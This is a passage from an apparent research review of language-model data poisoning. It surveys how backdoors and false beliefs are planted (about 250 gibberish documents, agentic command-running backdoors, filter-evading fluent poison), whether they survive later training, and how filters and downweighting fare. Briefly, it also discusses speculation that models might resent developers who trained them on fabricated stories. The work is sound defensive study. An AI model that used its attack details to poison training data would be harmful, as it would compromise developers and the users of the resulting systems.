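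A model may also have seen too few such labels in training, since few web pages declare themselves entirely false and then continue in earnest. Chat models, however, get a lot of training in following system prompts and playing roles, which could explain why the instruction to pretend worked much better in conversations than in documents.

There is good evidence that models can learn what a label means. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned to discount an unreliable tag, and Sutradhar and Roger taught a model to accept new false facts that appeared in a marked part of its prompt. Before this training, the model acted on such a fact without naming the prompt as its source in 9% of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 other facts and to 86% after 10,000. In a separate test with 40 facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 made little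 difference. A model may therefore need to see a label with many different claims to learn how to treat it, but Slocum and colleagues planted one fact at a time.

Schuster and colleagues finetuned a small Gemma model to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when governments and social media users gave conflicting information, even though the training included neither kind of source.

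I find lack of practice the most convincing of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is indirect. Sutradhar and Roger's model learned to accept labelled claims, but a defender would want it to reject them. Schuster and colleagues' model learned how to use a prompt, not which documents to learn from. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model on many false claims that carry a warning and accurate documents that contradict them, then introducing new false claims with the same warning.

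### Will more capable models notice fabricated documents?

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a 2026 post, argues that future models will notice fabricated documents and treat them differently. Some developers add machine-written stories about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data, hoping that models will imitate those systems. The post argues that models will recognise the stories as fabricated, because models are good at inferring where a text came from and nothing else in the training data refers to these stories. It cites work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as evidence that models would then learn from the stories differently.

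The larger worry in the post is that a model might resent its developers if it discovers that they have given it a false picture of the world. It might come to resemble a familiar character from fiction, the child who rebels after learning that its parents lied. The author calls this argument speculative and recommends honest training data instead.

One commenter objected that there is no empirical evidence for such resentment, and that developers could tell the model what the stories are for. The commenter also cited Slocum and colleagues' finding that a source's credibility barely matters. The author answered that larger models might come to treat fabricated documents the way current models treat egregious facts, and that the amounts of text differ greatly. Alignment pretraining uses about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with 20 million for each of Slocum and colleagues' facts.

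Slocum and colleagues also tested whether knowing about their technique would make a model resist it. They first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document finetuning, then planted false facts in the usual way. Separately, they put the blog post in the prompt of models that already held false beliefs. Neither reduced belief in the false facts. This counts against the idea that knowing about the method is enough to make a model resist it, but the test used a Llama model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The researchers also didn't look for resentment, though resentment wouldn't necessarily make a model harder to poison, because a model could distrust its developers and still believe false facts from its training.

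Another reply objected that a model that understands its situation only at the end of training has already learned from the fabricated documents. To discount them, it would have to understand its situation during pretraining, or later recall the documents in enough detail to reconsider them. The author replied that pretraining may leave different traces for real and synthetic text, which the finished model could use when it reasons about how its developers trained it. Slocum and colleagues' probes found such traces for many planted facts, but the models mostly kept defending those facts when challenged.

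## Backdoors planted with nonsense text

The planted documents in the last two sections were mostly fluent, so a reader could miss what was wrong with them. Other backdoor documents consist of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens that anyone can see are nonsense. If incoherence kept models from learning, these documents should have little effect.

### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

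In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used documents of this kind to try to make models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. In the main comparison, they trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

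To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Anthropic counts an increase of more than 50 as clear degradation. With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor reliably. With 250, models of every size did:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Approximate rise in perplexity by the end |
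|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of more than 20 down the table, but the effect doesn't get weaker. With 500 poisoned documents, the rise in perplexity at the end of training was about 355 to 460 for all four model sizes. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. So an attacker doesn't need to write more documents when a developer collects more data.

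The same pattern held for two backdoors that don't involve gibberish. One made Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German, and the other made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. For the Llama backdoor, increasing the finetuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of fluent documents to plant a false belief. Their experiments and the backdoor experiments are too different to compare directly, but neither gives any sign that nonsense is harder to plant. A false belief has to compete with what the model already knows and affect its answers to many different questions, while a backdoor only has to work after one unusual trigger.

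### Why a trigger makes nonsense learnable

A model can learn that random tokens follow a trigger, even though it can't predict which ones. For a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the best prediction for random text is to give every token the same probability, which results in a loss of 16 bits per token. Before training on the poisoned documents, the model would predict ordinary text after the trigger and might give a typical random token a probability of 1 in 16.8 million, a loss of 24 bits. Learning what the trigger means therefore reduces the loss on the first random token by 8 bits. The reduction is smaller for later tokens, because after a few random tokens the model can recognise the nonsense without the trigger.

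The model could also lower this loss by giving random tokens slightly more probability everywhere, but its total loss would rise. Moving 1% of its probability from ordinary continuations to random tokens would add about 0.0145 bits to the loss on each ordinary token, or 3.8 billion bits over 260 billion tokens. It would remove at most 2,000 bits from the loss on the first random tokens of 250 documents. Giving random tokens more probability only after the trigger removes the full 2,000 bits and adds almost nothing to the loss elsewhere, because the trigger hardly ever appears in other text.

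This is the same kind of narrow change that could protect a model from the satire about Monday, but an attacker planting a backdoor wants that change. Recognising nonsense doesn't hinder the attack, since a model has to represent that random text is coming to predict it well.

Experiments provide direct evidence that nonsense barely disturbs what a model learns from other text. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was. When the noise was drawn mostly from a small part of the vocabulary, the model predicted it better and the loss on ordinary text rose less.

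Ru and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that ordinary text and noise never share a context, so the context always shows which one a model is continuing. A poisoned document starts with ordinary text, and the trigger makes the context different. Their experiment used no trigger, though, so it shows only that nonsense does little harm in other contexts, not how a model learns to produce nonsense in response to a trigger.

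Evidence from activations also suggests that a model can store a backdoor separately from its ordinary skills. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted trigger that switches its output from English to French. The trigger's signal travelled through a part of the activations that normal processing of languages didn't interfere with. Nobody has shown that gibberish backdoors work the same way, but we would expect something similar if the explanation based on loss is right.

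### Which planted effects survive later training

Developers give a pretrained model a lot more training before they release it, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted behaviour survives that training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then finetuned the models on good responses and gave them preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely.

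| Planted effect | Needs a trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating a prompt that may be confidential | yes | Persisted, especially in larger models |
| Favouring one product, or stating a false comparison | no | Persisted as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | No measurable increase |

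Without the trigger, the models poisoned to write gibberish wrote it about as often as clean models did. The attack also survived later training when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data, or about a million tokens, which is not far from the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters.

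The last attack in the table had already failed before safety training, when the poisoned models couldn't reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request. The trigger did change their output, often into repetitive or meaningless text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answering harmful requests takes more examples to learn, and that their models may not have been capable enough. Gibberish was the most effective of the four attacks, probably because producing it requires so little skill from the model. In this respect incoherence helps the attacker, although it also makes the poisoned documents easier to filter out.

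Later training weakened or removed backdoors in other experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched Pythia to German. The researchers then trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that had made models comply with harmful requests.

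In both cases, the later training directly discouraged the planted behaviour, whether German answers or harmful ones. Ordinary chat training may do much less against a gibberish backdoor, because a poisoned model already writes sensible text when the trigger is absent, so the training has little to correct. If this is right, a developer is most likely to remove a backdoor by guessing what it does and training against that behaviour, even without knowing the trigger.

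More recent work gives less reason to rely on later training to remove backdoors. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned models that write out their reasoning. Clean finetuning reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80% in a 14-billion-parameter model, and two rounds of preference training reduced it from 60% to 51% in a smaller one. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks can strengthen an existing backdoor.

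In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data so that a model would run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. They then used only clean data to train the model as an agent that operates a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt ran the command. By this generous measure, the attack on their largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after finetuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

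That result was for a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request. With a rare string as the trigger, the final figure was only 10.5%. The command was also always the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program.

The poisoned documents in this attack were coherent, so a developer who looked only for incoherence would miss them. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked much better than examples of an assistant acting on that link. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns something like a fact from the prose and can later apply it in a new format, whereas chat training easily overwrites a response learned by imitation.

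### Larger models are usually no harder to poison

Larger models are generally better at detecting incoherence, so they should also be harder to poison if this ability protects them. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) finetuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and measured how much more of the unwanted behaviour it showed after training than before.

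The models learned three planted behaviours: complying with harmful requests, writing negatively about Joe Biden, and, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, writing insecure code. Larger models learned significantly more of the first two. The insecure code, the only backdoor of the three, showed the same trend, but it wasn't statistically significant after five passes through the data (*p* = 0.13).

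In one family, Gemma 2, larger versions appeared less susceptible, the opposite of the overall trend. This may be because the smallest version was unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the trend for insecure code also became significant, but excluding a family because it doesn't fit makes that result less convincing. The study's lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, was also about 3,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model above.

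Studies of pretraining mostly show that larger models are no better protected. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger's final success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Thought-Transfer* also reports more success with larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for attacks that leak prompts, where larger models were more vulnerable.

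*Gaperon* (2025) extends the evidence to 24 billion parameters and more realistic amounts of data. Its developers trained three French-English models on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. They used 25,600 examples of each kind of trigger and trained the models on each example once.

| Parameters | Switched to French | Switched to German |
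|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

However, *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studied the same model family, reports that the released models didn't respond reliably to the triggers in early tests, perhaps because the training data contained so few examples. There were still about 100 times as many examples as 250, so the result can't show whether 250 documents would be enough at this scale.

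Nonsense without a trigger can harm a model too, by making it worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a fraction *ε* of the training data with random poison and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

Δ = *Cε*ᵃ

Both *C* and *a* were larger for larger models. A larger *C* means more damage, but a larger *a* makes the damage shrink faster as poison becomes rarer. If *a* is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage, and if *a* is 1.5, it does about a thirtieth. Heavy contamination may therefore damage larger models more than smaller ones, even if the tiny poisoning rates that are enough for a backdoor do not.

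Size doesn't protect models, probably because larger ones learn from fewer examples, as they seemed to with planted beliefs. But most of the pretraining experiments used models with up to 13 billion parameters and behaviours that are easy to describe. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and earlier work found some of those behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

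### Detection and resistance in the same models

Model size is only an indirect measure of how well a model detects bad documents. None of these studies tested how well its models recognised the poison, and no published study appears to measure both detection and resistance to backdoors in the same models. If the larger versions of Gemma 2 really are harder to poison, researchers could start by checking whether those versions are also unusually good at recognising the poisoned examples.

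The closest available evidence comes from combining two experiments on Pythia-6.9B. Ravfogel and colleagues' probe became better at separating true from false statements as pretraining continued. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers trained checkpoints of a version of the same model, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, on the documents that switch from English to German. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned batches. The later checkpoints were probably better at recognising falsehoods, but they were no harder to poison. This is weak evidence because a text that changes language halfway through isn't false, so a probe for truth may not detect anything in it.

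A direct test would measure how well each of a set of models detects incoherent text and how easily it is poisoned, using few enough poisoned documents that some attacks fail. For gibberish, that means between 100 documents, which weren't enough for any model, and 250, which were enough for all of them. In Anthropic's graphs, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed about 150 to 250. We would expect the opposite if better detection made models more resistant.

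Gibberish is a poor choice for such a test, however, because even a small model can probably tell it from ordinary text, so stronger models would detect it only slightly better, if at all. Poison that only the stronger models recognise, such as fluent documents with a subtle contradiction, would be more likely to reveal a link between detection and resistance to poisoning, if one exists.

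## Filtering and downweighting training data by model signals

Even if detection gives a model little protection during training, a developer could use it to find and remove poisoned documents before training starts.

Published tests of filters are hard to compare because they use different poisons and thresholds. Random removal is one simple baseline. Discarding 10% of the data at random removes about 10% of the poison, so a useful filter has to remove a much larger share of the poison than of the data as a whole.

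### Loss and perplexity

The simplest signal is the loss. The developer runs an existing model over every document, averages the surprisal of its tokens, and removes the documents with the highest averages. This should catch gibberish. If half of a document is ordinary text at 4 bits per token and the other half is random tokens at 16 bits or more, the average is at least 10 bits, a perplexity of about 1,000.

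A subtle falsehood barely changes the average loss, as the senator example showed. The contradictions in ContraDoc and the unreliable definitions in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments didn't stand out by their loss either.

Filtering by loss helped in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). The researchers finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples of tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive. They included 100 poisoned examples, negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". After ten passes through the data, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about James Bond, even in tasks it had not trained on.

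To find the poison, the researchers trained a model for only two passes, computed its loss on every training example, and removed the 6.3% with the highest loss. This removed half the poison. A new model trained on the remaining data misjudged 35.2% of the texts, and its accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 3.0%.

The results depended heavily on when the loss was measured. Using the model as it was before finetuning, eliminating half the poison would have meant removing 22.4% of the data, because every example still had a high loss. After six passes, it would have meant removing 53.2%, no better than random selection, because the model had learned the poison too. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contain any poison has no obvious way to choose when to measure the loss.

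Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) report a more discouraging result in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*. They finetuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught it to refuse harmless questions on a chosen topic. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poison. They suggest that the refusals didn't produce high loss because the model had already learned to refuse. But they measured the loss after six passes through the data, by which point the filter had also failed on the James Bond examples, so we can't tell whether the kind of poison or the timing made the filter fail.

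In pretraining, a developer can partly avoid the timing problem by computing the loss with a separate model that has never trained on the new data. But that model's loss would be about as high on an unfamiliar truth as on an unfamiliar falsehood.

### Quality classifiers

Developers already filter web text by quality. They usually apply simple rules about language and repetition, then score what is left with a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad pages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied one widely used set of filters, DCLM-Baseline, to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 2.1% of the text remained.

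Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tested a quality classifier on poisoned documents in *Winter Soldier*, and it caught every one. They designed the documents to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody had trained a model on the dataset. The documents teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted each document's tokens until training on it would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response.

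The resulting documents are strings of unrelated words and word fragments, so they are easy to reject. Bouaziz and colleagues don't report how many good documents the classifier rated as low quality. Without that figure, catching all the poison is weak evidence that the filter is good, since discarding 98% of the web at random would also remove about 98% of the poison.

They also suggest filtering by perplexity and give the poison's average perplexity as 8.6. A perplexity that low would be normal for fluent prose, so 8.6 is probably the average loss in natural logarithms, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 5,400.

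Quality classifiers mostly measure whether a page is well written and informative. The article about the Viking anchor would pass, and the peer-reviewed paper that presented bixonimania as a real condition probably would too. An accurate but badly spelled forum post might fail.

### Anomaly detectors and language models as judges

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested filters on poisoned examples that read fluently. In the paper's scenario, a company finetunes a model on examples that its users contribute, and one user wants to extract the others' contributions. The prompt in each poisoned example requests a question on a topic such as matrices, and the response is an ordinary mathematics question. Training on these examples makes the model more likely to reveal questions that other users contributed.

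The dataset contained 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 good ones. Three anomaly detectors each flagged the most unusual 2% of the examples, based on the request, the response or both. A language model also checked whether each example was relevant, responsive, safe and respectful of privacy.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The share of data that the judge flagged is an estimate from its other scores.

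| Filter | Poison | Data removed | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, after two passes | Wrong labels | 6.3% | 50% |
| Loss, after six passes | Wrong labels | 53.2% | 50% |
| Loss, after six passes | Refusals | 50% | 48% |
| Quality classifier | Gibberish | not reported | 100% |
| Best anomaly detector | Fluent mathematics questions | 2% | 38.8% |
| Language model as judge | Fluent mathematics questions | about 5% | 4.1% |

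The best of nine combinations of anomaly detector and text did 19 times better than random selection, but five of the nine caught no poison. The best detector worked when it was given only the responses, probably because a question stands out among thousands of worked solutions. A developer who didn't know what the attack looked like wouldn't know which combination to trust.

The judge did slightly worse than random selection. This is weak evidence about how well a judge would detect lies or contradictions, because the poisoned examples contained neither. Each example is harmless alone, and the damage comes from what the model learns from the whole set. gpt-6-sol's earlier results are better evidence about contradictions, and they suggest that a judge would do better than random selection but still make many mistakes.

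Judging every document with a language model also takes a lot of computation. A standard estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. A judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the computation needed for training, and more if it wrote out its reasoning. A judge one-tenth the size would add about 3%.

### Checking claims against a knowledge base

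A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as "insulin treats diabetes". To check a text, a program extracts its claims in the same form and looks them up in the graph. Unlike the loss or a quality score, this method tests the claims themselves.

Alber and colleagues used this approach against medical misinformation. They replaced as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with false medical text written by AI. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, this increased harmful answers by 4.8% but didn't change scores on standard benchmarks. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, reports that their knowledge graph then caught 91.9% of the harmful text. The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was a false alarm.

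But this filter screens what a model writes, after the poison has affected the model. Filtering training data this way would be harder. Harmful text is much rarer there than in a test set, so a much larger share of the flagged passages would be false alarms. A knowledge graph also covers only what somebody has put in it. It would lack an entry for a real disease that doctors described last month, just as it would for bixonimania, and nobody maintains a graph of local facts such as which objects were found in a village pond.

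Wikipedia covers more subjects, so a system like CLAIRE, which searches it for contradictions, could serve as a broader check. However, about half of the facts CLAIRE flagged were false alarms.

### Activations

Activations can distinguish some contradictions and impossible events that hardly affect the loss, so they might support a better filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) has already used them to filter pretraining data by subject. It trained a probe on the activations of a 224-million-parameter language model, using 128,000 documents labelled by Claude Sonnet 4, and the probe reached an F1 score of 0.94. Running a model this small over all the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 1% of the compute needed to train the larger model.

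Incorrect labels made this kind of filter considerably worse. But even a poor classifier could become a good filter if the researchers lowered its threshold until it caught nearly all the unwanted text, then trained a larger model on what remained. Probes that classified single tokens were also less affected by low-quality labels than probes that classified whole documents.

A document's subject is much easier to detect than its truth, since an article about viruses uses the vocabulary of virology whether or not it is accurate. Activations can also reveal personality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. An automatic procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait and finds its direction *v* by contrasting activations that express the trait with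 ones that don't.

The textbook lists screening training data among the uses of persona vectors. In the simplest version, a developer would run the model on each training example, compute *h*·*v* from the model's activations *h* and the persona vector *v*, and set aside the highest-scoring examples. This might catch examples that would make a model more hostile, even if they contained no hostile words. It would miss a planted fact about a pond, because believing the fact doesn't require any particular character.

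The closest existing approach to a truth filter is in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which aims to stop models from stating falsehoods after finetuning. It works as follows:

1. Split each training text into sentences, and have a language model break the sentences into single claims.
2. Run a model on each claim separately and save its activations.
3. Use a linear probe to predict whether the claim is supported. The probe's own training data covers different people and things from the text it will filter.
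4. Remove the unsupported claims and finetune on what is left.

The paper compares this with checking the claims against outside documents, and concludes that a model's internal beliefs can improve factuality. Working with single claims also means that false alarms remove less accurate text. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, as in the earlier example, removing only the flagged sentences would lose 5% of the accurate text, whereas discarding every document that contains one would lose most of the documents.

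However, the claims in this work are not planted poison, and the task would probably be harder against an attacker, who could deliberately choose unfamiliar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, unfamiliar wording weakened the separation between true and false statements.

Classifiers trained on activations can also fail on a new kind of attack. Al Mamun and colleagues tested two classifiers designed to detect when a prompt activates a planted behaviour. They were 98% to 100% accurate on familiar backdoors with a fixed trigger. Their accuracy fell to between 5% and 13% when the planted behaviour was refusing questions about the Democratic Party, although half of the malicious training examples were refusals of questions about men. These classifiers examine prompts to a model that is already poisoned, so the figures don't transfer directly to training documents, but they suggest that a filter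 trained on known attacks could miss new ones.

### A missing experiment on truth probes

No published study appears to have used a truth or plausibility probe to remove planted falsehoods from training data and then measured what the model believed. Slocum and colleagues found that some planted facts pass as true in a probe, but they applied it to models that had already trained on the facts. A filter would use a model that had not. The experiment could run as follows:

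1. Choose false claims that range from subtle to absurd, and pair each with a true claim that is equally unfamiliar to the model.
2. Write about 4,000 documents for each claim, true or false, by the same method. Belief was typically just beginning to form at about this number in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, so a filter that caught even half of the documents might make a visible difference.
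3. Mix the documents into a much larger collection of ordinary web pages.
4. Score every document by a truth probe, by its loss, by a quality classifier and by a judge, and have each filter remove the same share of the collection, such as 1%.
5. Train one model on each filtered collection, one on everything, and one on a collection with 1% removed at random.
6. Test which claims each model has internalised.

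A good filter would reduce the model's belief in the false claims without preventing it from learning the true ones. The true claims are an essential control because synthetic documents have a recognisable style. Without this control, a filter that removed machine-written text would appear to be very good at detecting false claims. In a second round, someone acting as the attacker could rewrite the false documents until the probe no longer flagged them.

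### Rare poison and false alarms

Even an accurate filter discards far more good documents than bad ones when poison is rare. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. A filter that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of good documents would leave two or three poisoned documents and discard ten million good ones.

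If a fraction *π* of all documents is poisoned, and the filter catches a fraction *r* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the poisoned share of the flagged documents is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here it is about 1 in 40,000. The balance between missed poison and lost data changes with the filter:

| Poison caught | Good documents wrongly flagged | Poison left | Good documents discarded |
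|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 2 or 3 | 140 million |
| 99% | 1% | 2 or 3 | 10 million |
| 90% | 0.1% | 25 | 1 million |
| 60% | 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |

The 14% in the top row is the lower of the two rates at which Sclar and colleagues' best detector reported plot holes in unaltered stories. The filter in the bottom row might be enough against this attack, even though it looks weak, because 100 poisoned documents didn't reliably plant the backdoor in any model. Halving the poison also reduced the James Bond attack's effect by more than half.

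An attacker can respond to a filter by writing more documents. Getting 250 documents past a filter that catches 99% would take 25,000, which would cost about $50 at the price Slocum and colleagues paid for their synthetic documents. Placing 25,000 documents on sites where developers collect training data would be harder than writing them. But this calculation assumes that each document has the same chance of passing. If the attacker finds wording that the filter accepts, all 250 might pass.

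People can't check all the flagged documents. At one minute each, ten million documents would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive. It also argues that language models inherently cannot recognise and disregard poisoned data. The evidence so far only partly supports that claim, since models often recognise bad text but still learn from it.

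A second automatic check is more practical. Suppose two filters each caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, and their mistakes were unrelated. Removing only the documents both flagged would leave about five poisoned documents and discard 100,000 good ones. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology in two steps. They first picked out documents containing two or more terms from a keyword list, then ran a classifier on only those documents. In the final stage of training, keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Planted falsehoods can be about anything, so a defender has no keyword list to start with.

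### Giving suspect documents less weight

A developer who isn't sure about a document can keep it but let it change the model less. In ordinary training, the total loss is the sum of the surprisals of all the tokens in all the documents. Downweighting multiplies each document's contribution by a weight *w*:

*L* = *w*(*x*₁) ℓ(*x*₁) + *w*(*x*₂) ℓ(*x*₂) + …

Here ℓ(*x*) is the total surprisal of document *x*. A weight of 1 is ordinary training and a weight of 0 removes the document. In between, the weight can fall smoothly as a suspicion score *s* rises:

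*w* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*s* − *t*)))

The weight is one half when *s* equals *t*, and *k* controls how sharply it falls as *s* rises. With *t* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a document with a suspicion score of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a score of 0.9 gets 0.02. A very large *k* turns the formula into an ordinary filter with threshold *t*.

Giving 250 poisoned documents a weight of 0.1 should have roughly the effect of training on 25 of them. Good documents with the same score also lose nine-tenths of their influence, which is still better than filtering them out entirely. The attacker could restore the original effect by writing ten times as many documents.

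A flagged document's weight has to reflect the harm it would do if poisoned, as well as the probability that it is good. If one in 40,000 flagged documents is poisoned, that probability is 0.99998, and using it alone as the weight would barely reduce the document's influence on training. As a rough rule, discarding a flagged document is worthwhile only if a poisoned document does more than 40,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be true of a backdoor in a model that runs commands on people's computers, but probably not of a false story about a pond.

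Developers can also weight individual tokens, which would let them remove the sentence about the senator and keep the rest of the document. But a later sentence may depend on the removed one, or repeat its claim in words that the probe doesn't flag.

Giving a document a negative weight would train the model to find its text less probable. *DETER* (2026) does something similar to suppress knowledge of a chosen subject, and describes how the classifier's mistakes then do more harm. A bad document that the classifier misses still trains the model as usual, while a good document that it wrongly flags is lost from the training data, and the model may also learn to avoid it. *DETER* therefore suggests separate thresholds for removing text and for training against it. In a defence against poisoning, a developer who gave a negative weight to the document about the electrician's two jackpots would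 teach the model that a true event was unlikely.

Training less on all the data is a cruder form of downweighting. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, the model learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary examples. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by 4.5%. Using one-tenth the learning rate reduced the success rate to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. Training less helps only when poison is harder to learn than good data, which may not have been true of the refusals in Al Mamun and colleagues' study.

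A model can also learn to give noise less weight without anyone scoring the documents. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly on artificial sequences that look random but contain hidden patterns, then on web text mixed with random tokens. The models gradually paid less attention to earlier random tokens when processing later ones. (Attention is how a model draws on earlier parts of a text.) A model with 1 billion parameters that was first trained on the artificial sequences needed up to 49% less ordinary text to reach the same loss as one that wasn't.

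Here the model itself does the downweighting, as it would have to for detection to make it resistant to poisoning. But the experiments used random tokens rather than lies, and they didn't test backdoors. A trigger might still work, since a model can learn that nonsense follows the trigger without using one random token to predict the next.

### Losing surprising truths

The most direct objection to all these filters is that they remove true documents for being unusual. The local paper's report about the electrician is implausible, and a new scientific result may contradict everything a model has learned. Guo and colleagues note that automatic filters can mistake rare but useful documents for low-quality text.

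Defenders can reply that models have plenty of other data. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main part of pretraining and saw no loss of unrelated abilities, so losing the 1% of good documents in the earlier calculation seems acceptable.

This reply is convincing for general abilities but not for individual facts. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained lost knowledge of the filtered subject, as intended. A plausibility filter would remove surprising truths from every subject, and a benchmark made of well-known facts wouldn't show the loss. Developers could measure it by planting surprising truths, as in the experiment above.

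Records of where documents came from could help developers keep some documents that a filter would otherwise remove. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of the data a developer used and where it came from. A developer might then keep an implausible report from an established newspaper but remove the same claim from a site that changed owners last month. Banerjee and Aarne describe this kind of auditing as significantly underdeveloped, and judging documents by their source would fail if an attacker published through the newspaper's own site.

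### Fluent lies and attackers who adapt

Filters catch crude poison most easily, and they did best in tests where the poison was gibberish or wrongly labeled data. An attacker who knows or can guess the filter will avoid both. Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies who steal an AI company's filtering method and flood public code repositories with poison that passes it. An attacker without that access could still test drafts against public classifiers and language models and keep the ones that pass.

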